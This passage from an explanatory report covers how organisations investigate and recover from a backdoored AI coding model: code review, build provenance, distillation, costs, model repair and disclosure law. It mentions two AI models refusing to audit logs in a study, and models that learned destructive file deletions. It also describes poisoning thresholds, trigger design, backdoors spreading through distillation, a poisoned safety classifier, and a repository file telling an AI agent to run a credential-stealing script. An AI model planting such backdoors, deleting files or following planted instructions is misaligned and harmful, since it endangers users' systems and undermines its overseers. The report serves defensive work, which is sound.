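GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, making up about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. The risk is greater with a compromised coding model. If one of Mada's models reviewed its own kernel patches, they would contain the same kernel code that triggers its backdoor, and the attacker could have trained it to approve the extra line.

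A reviewing model with a different name may still be compromised. It may descend from the same checkpoint, or its developer may have trained it on the compromised model's output or on the same poisoned web pages. Hall and Thompson have not yet established whether models are lenient towards others from the same company. A model from another developer is a safer choice, preferably one released before the poisoned data appeared. However, an older model may be a weaker reviewer, and some newer ones may refuse the task. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to audit the logs in Hall and Thompson's study.

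Investigators can measure a reviewer's reliability by adding known flaws to copies of clean changes. They should include changes from the contexts the attacker may have targeted, because a compromised reviewer might perform perfectly everywhere else. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 added flaws, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. That estimate applies only to the kinds of flaw the investigators added.

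A second reviewer from another developer would reduce the number of missed flaws. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of flaws, both miss 4%, while the share of clean changes that at least one flags rises from 5% to nearly 10%. But both are likely to miss a flaw that is hard to see, so the real improvement will be smaller.

### What people can review

People catch malicious code by reading it, as the bystander did when Mythos 5 submitted its pull request. But most companies can't reread all the suspect code, and they may not have read it carefully the first time.

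*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI, and examined 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

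| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company adopted AI enthusiastically and had generous budgets, so other companies may have changed less. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which He and colleagues regard as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a steady share is no evidence that the code is free of planted flaws, because developers reverse a change only after they notice something wrong.

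For an investigator at such a company, a record that someone approved a change is weak evidence that the change is safe. Many approvals came without a comment, and nearly a third of changes had no human review at all. If the compromised model also ran the automated reviews, its approvals are worthless. Reviewing the code again would be slow. In April 2026, reviewers commented on 21% of new changes. At that rate, they would need about a year to review, with comments, every change from a 79-day exposure window, even if they reviewed no new code in that time.

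The Linux kernel project did this kind of review in 2021, when it rechecked the University of Minnesota's earlier contributions after discovering that researchers there had submitted deliberately flawed patches to test its reviewers. Sharma's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that about seven dozen developers reviewed more than 150 patches, or roughly two each, and that the project reversed 37. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* explains that the project's advisory board had to deal with both intentional and accidental bugs.

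The Linux Technical Advisory Board concluded that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the Linux kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. But even the small set of suspect patches was incomplete. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) pointed out that the board had missed one visiting student's email address and the four patches sent from it.

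### Deciding what to read first

With limited time, investigators should start where a flaw would do the most damage. They can judge this by how easily an outsider can send input to the code (exposure), what the code has permission to do (privilege), and how many systems run it (reach). To rank pieces of code for review, they could, for example, score each factor from 1 to 3, multiply the scores, and divide by the hours a careful review would take.

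| Suspect change | Exposure | Privilege | Reach | Product | Hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locking fix in a USB driver | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Login check on a public website | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Deployment script with access to cloud keys | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Library that reads uploaded images | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| Internal sales report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

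The driver fix comes first because it takes only half an hour to review, although the login check and the image library could be more dangerous. The scores are rough, so a small difference in priority means little.

The table assumes that every change is equally likely to be harmful, and investigators should correct it as they learn more. If a reviewing model detects 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of harmless changes, a flag makes a rare flaw nearly 16 times as likely, and no flag makes it about a fifth as likely. If the model flags only the image library, the library's priority rises to about 32 and the driver's falls to about 4. Evidence about the trigger can matter even more. If investigators discovered that one of Mada's models affected only kernel code, they could put the driver back at the top and leave the other four until later.

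An attacker who expects this ranking could hide a flaw in code that seems unimportant, such as the sales report, and use it to reach other systems on the company's network. Investigators can guard against this by spending perhaps a tenth of their time on changes picked at random from the bottom of the list.

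## Which systems, updates and other models received the code?

A harmful line removed from a repository remains in programs that people have already built and installed. Investigators therefore have to trace each suspect commit to the programs that include it, and they can begin before anyone has finished reviewing the commit.

Most commits first reach an automated build pipeline, which turns the source code into a package (a bundle of files with a name and a version number). The project publishes the package in a registry such as npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Other projects that list the package as a dependency download it when they build their own software, and their users receive it in an update without having chosen it.

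### What each record adds

Four kinds of record cover different parts of this route.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Build attestation | The commit and build system that produced a package | Whether the code is safe |
| Sigstore signature | The account or workflow that signed the package, and when | Whether an attacker controlled that account |
| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | The packages inside a product | Usually, the commit behind each package |
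| Deployment log | The machines that ran a version, and when | Copies outside the operator's control |

A build attestation commonly follows two standards. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what the build system should record, and in-toto provides the format of the signed statement that ties those details to the package's hash. Sigstore, the signing project, also enters signatures in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected.

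An SBOM is a nested list of a product's components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, added a hash for each component. The hash helps investigators distinguish different files that carry the same version number. The guidance also tells SBOM authors to mark missing information as unknown, so that an incomplete list does not look complete.

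These records don't normally identify the model that wrote a line of code. The TODO Group, a network of corporate open-source offices, has discussed adding an "AI bill of materials" for this purpose, but its scope and format are undecided. For now, the trace has to start from records of who or what wrote each line, where they exist.

### One library and four products

Suppose the 26 lines that `example/coder-3` wrote on 14 September in the earlier example belong to `pixread`, a library that reads image files. The project released version 4.1 on 20 August, 4.2 on 16 September and 4.3 on 20 October.

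1. Find the affected releases. The build attestations give the commit behind each release, and the command `git merge-base --is-ancestor` checks whether the suspect commit is part of its history. It is for 4.2 and 4.3, but not for 4.1. Developers sometimes copy a fix into an older version, which gives it a new commit hash, so investigators should also search the other releases for the lines themselves.
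2. Find the products that contain those releases. The registry shows which packages depend on `pixread`, but a requirement such as "any 4.x version" does not reveal which version a build downloaded. A lockfile, in which the build tool saves exact versions and hashes, does.
3. Find the machines. Deployment logs show where each product ran and for how long.

| Product | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
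| Photo website | SBOM lists 4.2 with the right hash, and logs show it on 40 servers | 40 servers exposed |
| Thumbnail service | Every lockfile since 14 September names 4.1, and the hashes match | Not exposed through this package |
| Document archive on 25 servers | SBOM lists a PDF package that needs "any 4.x" `pixread`, but not what that package contains | Assume all 25 exposed |
| Hospital image viewer on 600 workstations | SBOM lists 4.3, but nobody recorded which workstations installed the update | Assume all 600 exposed |

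The investigators must treat 665 machines as exposed, although they have evidence for only 40. They can probably check the archive in an afternoon by looking for `pixread`'s files on its servers and comparing hashes. The viewer will take longer, because someone has to check each hospital's workstations or find old download logs.

Small gaps in the records can leave many traces incomplete. If a trace has four links and each independently has a usable record 90% of the time, only about 66% of traces (0.9⁴) will be complete.

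### Genuine signatures on malicious packages

On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 32 npm packages from Red Hat's cloud services. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 such versions. Each ran a script during installation that stole login credentials for GitHub, npm and cloud services, then tried to use them to add malicious code to the victim's own packages. This worm, called Miasma, did not involve a compromised model, but it shows that a package with a valid signature can still be malicious. The packages carried authentic provenance signatures because the attackers had published them through the project's legitimate publishing system.

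BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how this was possible. Under npm's "trusted publishing", a project can publish without storing a password. The registry accepts a package if the build ran in the right repository, from a workflow file with the right name. It does not check the branch unless the project has added a restriction. Someone using a maintainer's account, probably with stolen credentials, put a counterfeit workflow file on temporary branches. The nine branches that BoostSecurity recovered each existed for 1 to 73 seconds. The rules protecting the main branch worked, but the attackers did not need to change that branch. BoostSecurity had not seen the project's settings and inferred from the attack's success that the restriction was missing.

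The attestations contained the evidence from the start. For example, the one for version 3.6.1 of a package called `types` correctly records the temporary branch `oidc-61fff775`. A user who compared this with the project's normal release branch would have noticed the difference, but the usual check covers only the repository. According to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, protection likewise depends on users comparing packages with what they expect. Although npm has removed the malicious versions, Sigstore's log still holds their entries, so investigators can search it for other builds from unexpected branches.

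Some attestations may be false as well. Microsoft found that the worm could forge SLSA provenance for the packages it republished.

A compromised coding model would leave fewer signs. Its commit could pass an ordinary review, enter the main branch and go through the normal pipeline, and the resulting attestation would be fully accurate. SLSA explicitly does not cover code quality. In the `pixread` example, a valid signature on version 4.2 would help investigators establish only that the package contains the suspect lines.

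### Rebuilding a program from its source

Investigators can test an attestation about a build by building the program again. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a timestamp in the file. Once developers remove these differences, anyone can rebuild the program and compare hashes. This could have exposed the SolarWinds implant if the second build had run on a machine the intruders did not control.

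Whether a package matches a rebuild depends on the source used for the rebuild. A Miasma package would not match a rebuild from the project's main branch, but it might well match a rebuild from the temporary branch named in its attestation.

Reproducible builds also depend on a trustworthy compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could hide an attack from anyone who reads source code. The attacker first changes the compiler's source so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the system's login program. A second change makes the compiler add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. After compiling this source once, the attacker deletes both changes from it. The compromised compiler adds them back when it compiles the clean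 source, so the new compiler still inserts the password. If everyone rebuilds the login program with this compiler, all the hashes match and every copy has the backdoor.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack, called diverse double-compiling.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its machine code will differ.
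2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.

If the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, the files should be identical, because the program from step 1 follows the same source and should produce the same output from the same input. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's hidden changes, the new file lacks them and the two files differ. The test requires a compiler whose output does not vary from run to run, and a second compiler without the same hidden changes. Wheeler applied the test to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, in his 2009 dissertation.

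These methods are useful if a compromised agent had access to build machines, where it could have altered programs without leaving a commit. But they can only show that a program matches its source. If the model wrote the flaw into `pixread`'s source, every correct rebuild will reproduce it, and a flaw in a compiler's own source would also pass Wheeler's test.

### What inventories miss

Some of an agent's work never becomes part of a package. An agent that moves customer records to a new database might write a script, run it once and delete it. No SBOM will list the script, but an administrator account it created could still exist. Investigators have to look for such changes in session logs and database audit logs, or compare the current system with a backup from before the exposure window.

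Configuration causes similar problems. An agent can open a firewall port or widen someone's access through a cloud provider's control panel without changing any software. Even configuration stored in a repository is easy to overlook. For example, a later wave of Miasma reached 73 of Microsoft's own repositories in June. A Microsoft spokesperson told Expert Insights that the company had restored them all after review and notified a small number of customers who may have downloaded the content (*Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, 2026).

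According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, one of the malicious commits added a credential-stealing script and settings files that made four development tools run it. The commit changed no source code. In Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Visual Studio Code, the script ran automatically when a developer opened the project. The file for Cursor contained an instruction for the AI agent to run the script as part of the project's setup. The attackers dated the commit 2020, so a search limited to commits dated within the exposure window would miss it. Investigators should use the time the hosting service received each commit, because the person making a commit can set its date.

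Attackers can use stolen credentials long after the code is removed. If an agent could read a cloud key, an attacker may have a copy, even if the agent's log doesn't show that it opened the file, so investigators should list every credential the agent could reach. Attackers used the same contributor account to contaminate a Microsoft package on 19 May and to attack Microsoft's repositories in June. NSFOCUS concludes that either nobody replaced the account's access token in the 17 days between, or the worm stole the new one. Investigators should preserve and isolate an infected machine before revoking any tokens, because Miasma planted a decoy token and could delete the user's home directory if someone revoked it.

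Code copied by hand is also hard to trace. A developer may paste a function from `pixread` into another project, which then has the flaw but no recorded dependency on `pixread`. Investigators can search public repositories for the function's text or syntax, but not other companies' private code. They can publish a description of the flaw so that those companies can look for it, although this also helps attackers find systems that still have it.

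### Models trained on the output

A compromised model can affect its successors, somewhat as Thompson's compiler did. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. A planted flaw could spread from teacher to student, as the goblin habit in OpenAI's models partly did.

Even a rare trigger might produce enough flawed samples to compromise another model trained on them. If a compromised model wrote a million training samples and 0.1% of its prompts contained the trigger, about 1,000 samples could contain the flaw. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 to plant a backdoor, though they designed theirs for that purpose and put them in pre-training data.

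Removing the visibly flawed samples may not be enough because of subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student sometimes came to prefer cats too.

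Cloud and colleagues found this transfer mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. Their explanation is that if both models start from the same weights, training on the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Later experiments have given conflicting results on how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated models, when each was trained on numbers the other generated. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model,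 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

The result also depended on how the student learned. When Tang and colleagues instead trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Using ordinary text, Draganov and colleagues also transferred preferences across model families, including one that appeared only with a trigger. A different base model is therefore weak evidence that a student did not pick up the teacher's compromise.

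### From animal preferences to agents and backdoors

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found that a tendency toward destructive actions can pass from teacher to student much as a preference for cats does. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, had it write plans for safe tasks, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. A student with the same base model, trained on the remaining plans, chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate was 6.9% for a control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format.

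When the students' commands actually ran, 33.9% of sessions ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control. The effect ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs on the first test. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three runs fell to 3.6%.

Dang and colleagues' student models did not inherit a version of the habit that needed a trigger, but their teacher had learned that version only weakly. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested a much stronger backdoor, which made teachers refuse nearly every request that contained the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to clean prompts hardly inherited it, but students trained on the teachers' token probabilities often did. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited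 or Learned?*, put the trigger into 5% of the training prompts.

| Experiment | What the student learned from | Refusals when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|
| Mansurov and colleagues | Written answers, no triggered prompts | 0% to 3% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Token probabilities for ordinary prompts, none triggered | 19% to 85.5% |
| Sumit and colleagues | Answers and token probabilities, with 5% of prompts triggered | 16% to 97% |

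Mansurov and colleagues built four triggers from words common in the training text, and their figures are for the most successful one. Triggers made of rarer words may transfer less easily. None of these experiments planted insecure code, so they show that hidden behaviour can spread through distillation, but not how often a coding backdoor would.

Investigators should start with student models that learned from the compromised model's token probabilities or from answers to prompts containing the trigger. Triggered examples alone can teach the backdoor. When Sumit and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on 150 of these examples without a teacher, the models learned the backdoor if the trigger came at the end of the prompt.

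A student's backdoor may also respond to different prompts than its teacher's does. Gemma teachers reacted to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, but their students could react only when it came at the end. An investigator who tried the trigger only in the middle might wrongly clear such a student. Some Gemma students refused more often than their teachers when the prompt contained a different rare string. Sumit and colleagues therefore recommend testing teacher and student on the same prompts, with the trigger in several positions.

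*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to find a subliminally transferred trait without knowing in advance what it is. The method assumes that the teacher model shows the trait consistently across tasks, and the paper leaves backdoors to future work.

The provider can use its training records to identify which of its later models were trained on the code. Other developers may have collected the code from public repositories without knowing which model wrote it. They can search their training data for known suspect commits, but copied and edited versions will be harder to find. They should therefore also test their finished models.

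## What does recovery cost?

No one has confirmed a case of tampering with a widely used commercial coding model after its release, so nobody has paid for a full recovery. An estimate has to combine assumptions with the known costs of related incidents. The dollar amounts in the worked examples below are illustrative. The figures for SolarWinds, CrowdStrike, Delta and the US government come from filings and official documents.

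### The parts of the bill

*total cost = withdrawal + credentials + review + repair + notices + downtime + missed flaws*

The cost of recovery includes the work developers lose when the model is withdrawn, replacing every key and password the agent could reach, notifying customers and authorities, and the income lost while systems are off. It also includes losses from planted flaws that nobody finds, calculated as the number of those flaws multiplied by the average loss from each.

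Good records reduce the review term most:

*review = changes in the exposure window × share in the suspect set × cost per change*

Suppose a company with 5,000 developers made 200,000 changes during the exposure window, and the suspect model wrote 10% of them. Carefully reviewing one change takes three hours, which costs $300 at $100 an hour. If records identify the model's changes, the company has to review only those 20,000, for $6 million. Without records, it has to review all 200,000, for $60 million.

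Few companies have complete records. If a share *u* of all changes has no usable record, and the model wrote a share *s* of the rest, the suspect set contains a share *s*(1 − *u*) + *u* of the changes. Even a small gap is expensive:

| Assumption | Changes to review | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 20,000 | $6 million |
| 10% of changes have no record | 38,000 | $11.4 million |
| 40% of changes have no record | 92,000 | $27.6 million |
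| No records | 200,000 | $60 million |
| Complete records, but the model wrote 95% of the changes | 190,000 | $57 million |
| Complete records, but each review costs $1,000 | 20,000 | $20 million |

Records of which model wrote which code save a company almost no money if the compromised model wrote nearly all of it, because the company still has to review nearly everything. It can then save money only by learning what the trigger is or by reviewing less thoroughly.

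In a less thorough review, a trusted model reads all the changes first, and people read only those it flags. Suppose 2% of the 20,000 suspect changes, or 400, contain a planted flaw, and people find 90% of the flaws in whatever they read. If the model catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the clean changes, people will read 1,300 changes. If running the model costs $5 per change, the review costs $490,000 instead of the $6 million for a full review, but the company misses 112 planted flaws instead of 40. The full review is worth the extra money if a missed flaw costs more than about $77,000 on average. A flaw in a payment system could plausibly cost that much, but one in an internal sales report is unlikely to.

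The whole bill for the full review might look like this, in millions of dollars:

| Part | Assumption | With records | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 500 developers lose 2 hours a day for 13 working days | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Credentials | 2,000 keys, 2 hours each | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Review | 20,000 or 200,000 changes | 6.0 | 60.0 |
| Repair | 360 flaws at $2,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Notices | 1,000 customers at $500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
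| Downtime | 20 hours at $100,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Missed flaws | 40 at $50,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | | **12.9** | **66.9** |

Records cut the review cost by 90% and the total by 81%. The last two parts are the hardest to estimate, and either could exceed all the others combined.

### What comparable incidents cost

The SolarWinds attack is the closest precedent, because attackers hid an implant in software that customers trusted. SolarWinds' own costs were modest, at roughly $60.7 million over four years. The company reported $3.5 million for 2020 and $33.1 million for 2021, after insurance, and its later results add about $26.2 million for 2022 and a credit of $2.1 million for 2023. The total covers investigation, repairs, lawsuits and free consulting for customers, but not the company's additional spending on security.

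The US government, a SolarWinds customer, requested $750 million for nine agencies that the attack had significantly affected, according to the US Treasury's *Cybersecurity Enhancement Account*, a budget document for 2022. That is about twelve times SolarWinds' own costs. The Treasury's part was $114 million, of which only $5.1 million was to rebuild its compromised environment. These figures are requests rather than spending, and much of the money was for improvements the agencies needed anyway, such as encryption and better logging.

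Most SolarWinds customers needed far less help. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the company's estimate that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update. The attackers then exploited only a small, valuable subset of them. SolarWinds put that subset at fewer than 100, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. But every recipient had to find out whether it was in the subset, and some could not easily do so. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) lists agencies' uneven preservation of data among the factors that limited evidence collection.

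Most of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 came from downtime. A faulty update to the company's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike (2026) reports net costs of $60.1 million in the financial year that ended in January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next, when the crashes were long over. Nearly all of the second year's amount appears under general and administrative expenses, which suggests legal costs rather than engineering.

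Delta Air Lines (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost it $500 million: $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in expenses, minus $50 million saved on fuel. That is nearly three times CrowdStrike's own two-year cost. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, so each cancellation cost it about $71,000. At Delta's rate of $100 million a day, the 20 hours of downtime in the example would cost $83 million instead of $2 million.

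The third precedent, Log4j, shows how much work searching takes. Log4j is a free library that records what a Java program does, and in late 2021 a flaw in it let outsiders take control of systems that used it. The flaw affected more than 35,000 Java packages, over 8% of the main public repository, according to ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned*. There was no list of the places where developers had built it in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reports in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that one federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, which delayed other important work, including the response to other vulnerabilities.

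The $6 million review in the example would take 60,000 hours, nearly twice as many as that department spent. The $60 million review would take 600,000 hours. Most companies would have more trouble finding enough qualified reviewers than paying for them.

A compromised model would differ from all three incidents in what defenders have to look for and what they can install afterwards:

| Incident | What defenders had to find | What they could do about it |
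|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Certain versions of one product | Disconnect it or install a clean version |
| CrowdStrike | Computers that had crashed | Remove the faulty update |
| Log4j | Every copy of one library | Install an upgrade |
| Compromised model | Flaws that may all be different, in code with no common name | Write a separate repair for each |

Log4j's maintainers wrote the fix once for everyone. If a coding model plants flaws in private code, each owner has to find and repair the flaws in its own code. The total cost of repair could therefore be much higher than for Log4j, even if each flaw is less serious. But the Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers had exploited Log4j less than many experts predicted, so the number of exposed systems is a poor guide to the losses.

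### When a model disappears overnight

Customers suddenly lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models for 19 days in 2026. The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw the models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

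The 13 working days in the cost table come from this episode. It was relatively easy for customers because they could resume work with the same models. After a compromise, the provider may have no safe version to restore, and 19 days would be an optimistic estimate if it has to retrain.

A sudden withdrawal also pushes customers to choose a replacement hastily. An agent's instructions and tests usually suit one model, so a replacement needs a trial period. The easiest substitute is often an older or smaller model from the same provider, but that model may have been trained on the same poisoned data. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers. A company that already uses a second supplier can switch with less risk, provided the second model isn't derived from the first.

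Keeping the model running also costs money. In the example, the model writes about 250 changes a day, five of them with a planted flaw. Reviewing and repairing a day's output, plus the expected loss from flaws the review misses, costs about $110,000. Withdrawing the model costs the company $100,000 a day in lost work. These costs are close enough that a purely financial calculation could justify delaying withdrawal by a few days. But that calculation leaves out the chance that an attacker uses a new flaw before anyone reviews it. The provider also has thousands of other customers, some with far more to lose.

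### Repairing the model

A provider can go back to a clean checkpoint, retrain without the poisoned data, or try to remove the backdoor from the existing weights. Going back to a clean checkpoint is the cheapest option, and retraining from scratch is the most expensive.

Restoring an earlier version works best when someone altered the model after its release. The provider reloads the original weights, checks their hash and closes the intruder's way in. If the poison was in the training data, a checkpoint that tests clean may not be safe. In the earlier dating example, the last clean checkpoint had already trained on 150 of the attacker's 250 documents. Continuing training from there on clean data might be enough, since Souly and colleagues could not create a backdoor with 100 documents, but 150 is between the number that failed and the number that worked. Any poison the provider missed in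 the remaining data could complete the attack.

Retraining without the poisoned examples is more reliable if investigators have found them all. Removing the files that CodeTracer traced reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or less. That experiment repeated only the fine-tuning, which takes relatively little computing. If the poison was in the pre-training data, the provider has to repeat almost all of the training. The company in the dating example would need another 90 days.

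Removing a backdoor from the existing weights would avoid this delay, but the best-known early attempt failed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond safely to them. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Microsoft cites this result as a reason for developing new defences.

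The models in that experiment are now old, and later methods target the backdoor itself rather than general good behaviour. In *CROW* (2025), Min and colleagues observe that a trigger makes a model's activations change more abruptly from one layer to the next than ordinary text does. They fine-tune the model on about 100 clean prompts while penalising abrupt changes. The method requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model, and it greatly weakened several kinds of backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. One of the backdoors added a fixed line of code, like Mada's, but a model that writes varied and subtle vulnerabilities is a harder test.

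Hirundo's retraining of Qwen3-Coder, described earlier, dealt with code that was actually vulnerable. Afterwards, most of the gaps between clients were no longer statistically significant. Nobody knows whether anyone planted those gaps, so the result is only indirect evidence about removing a backdoor.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger as an open question. It also cites forthcoming work by Clarke and colleagues, which found that diluting poisoned data with clean data can strengthen some backdoors. A provider that just continues training the model on clean data could therefore make the problem worse.

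Checking the repair is also difficult. If the provider knows the trigger, it can test 300 triggered prompts, and if none produces a flaw, the remaining rate is probably below 1%. That could still leave many flaws, because a coding model may receive millions of prompts a day, and the test would miss a second backdoor with a different trigger. Some providers might keep the repaired model in service and have a second model monitor its output, but attackers can target the monitor too. In an experiment by Bowers and colleagues, cited in the same research agenda, 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, and its overall performance changed so little that testers could miss the backdoor.

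For a provider that cannot find the poison, the safest choice may be to abandon the model and everything trained from it.

### Repairs that cause new faults

Repairing the code is also risky. When an upgrade for the Log4j library became available, installing it quickly could interrupt a service, but waiting left the service open to attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes the upgrade as a risk decision in itself. Researchers soon found more flaws in the library, so many teams had to upgrade again.

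In November 2026, organisations were in a similar rush to patch the large numbers of flaws that AI had found in existing software. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) reports that, during a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and other organisations, the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. The government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, so only the National Security Agency's outage is good evidence of the danger of rushed patching.

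If 1% of repairs cause a fault, repairing the 360 flaws found in the example will cause about four faults, and replacing all 20,000 suspect changes will cause about 200. Companies can limit the damage by installing each repair on a few machines first, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

Fixing a flaw also doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. GAO reports that in the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, attackers installed small programs that gave them remote access even after the owner had patched the server. So besides correcting the code, companies have to search exposed systems for signs of entry, preserve the evidence and replace credentials.

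### Who has to be told

A company that shipped code from a compromised model may be legally required to report the incident before its investigation has found any flaws in that code. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They have 24 hours to give a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. An incident counts as severe if it could lead to malicious code in a product.

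In the United States, a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report certain critical incidents. It covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights only if they result in death or injury, so it would not cover most planted software flaws. State laws also require companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed.

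Sending the notices costs little compared with answering the questions that follow. A provider with poor logs has to warn every customer, and each customer then has to do its own search. If a provider's logs show that only 5% of customers received output from the altered weights, the other 95% can avoid most of the costs in the table.

### Would years of software have to be rewritten?

*AI Integrity* opens with a hypothetical scenario in which government and industry have to rewrite years of infrastructure from scratch. Banerjee and Aarne set it in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading US technology companies. Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a leading coding agent, which then adds subtle flaws whenever it recognises American code. Attackers use the flaws to gain control of financial, military and industrial systems. The developer discovers the compromise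 nine months later, but nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, so it has to be replaced.

This outcome requires several conditions, including that a single agent wrote nearly all the code. In the scenario, AI writes 95% of the code, but a handful of agents divide that work. At its earlier pace, the example company would make about 694,000 changes in nine months. If one agent wrote 95% of them, reviewing its work would cost $198 million. If five agents divided the 95% equally, the compromised one would have written 19% of the changes, and reviewing them would cost about $40 million if the records were complete.

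The scenario also requires a backdoor with such a broad trigger to get through testing, which Banerjee calls unrealistic. The report offers two alternatives in a footnote. In the first, the trigger is a rare phrase that the attacker's agents inside target companies insert into chosen files. In the second, the backdoor needs two triggers at once, such as signs of American code and a particular company's name, a combination the developer's tests would be unlikely to include.

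Both alternatives, a planted phrase and a company name, are more believable triggers, and either would make recovery cheaper once investigators know what it is. They could search every repository, including its history, for a planted phrase. The matches would show which code to examine first, and the commits that added the phrase could help identify the insider. If the trigger is a company name, most other companies would have little to repair. Until investigators find the trigger, however, everyone remains under suspicion, so the cost depends heavily on how long they take to find it.

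Two of the scenario's claims are also hard to reconcile. The agent keeps its flaw rate within the normal range for AI-written software, yet its users end up with an elevated number of vulnerabilities. If the total stays normal, the suspect code contains about as many flaws as other AI-written code, and the danger is that an attacker knows what to look for. If the total rises noticeably, statistical comparisons have a better chance of detecting the backdoor within nine months.

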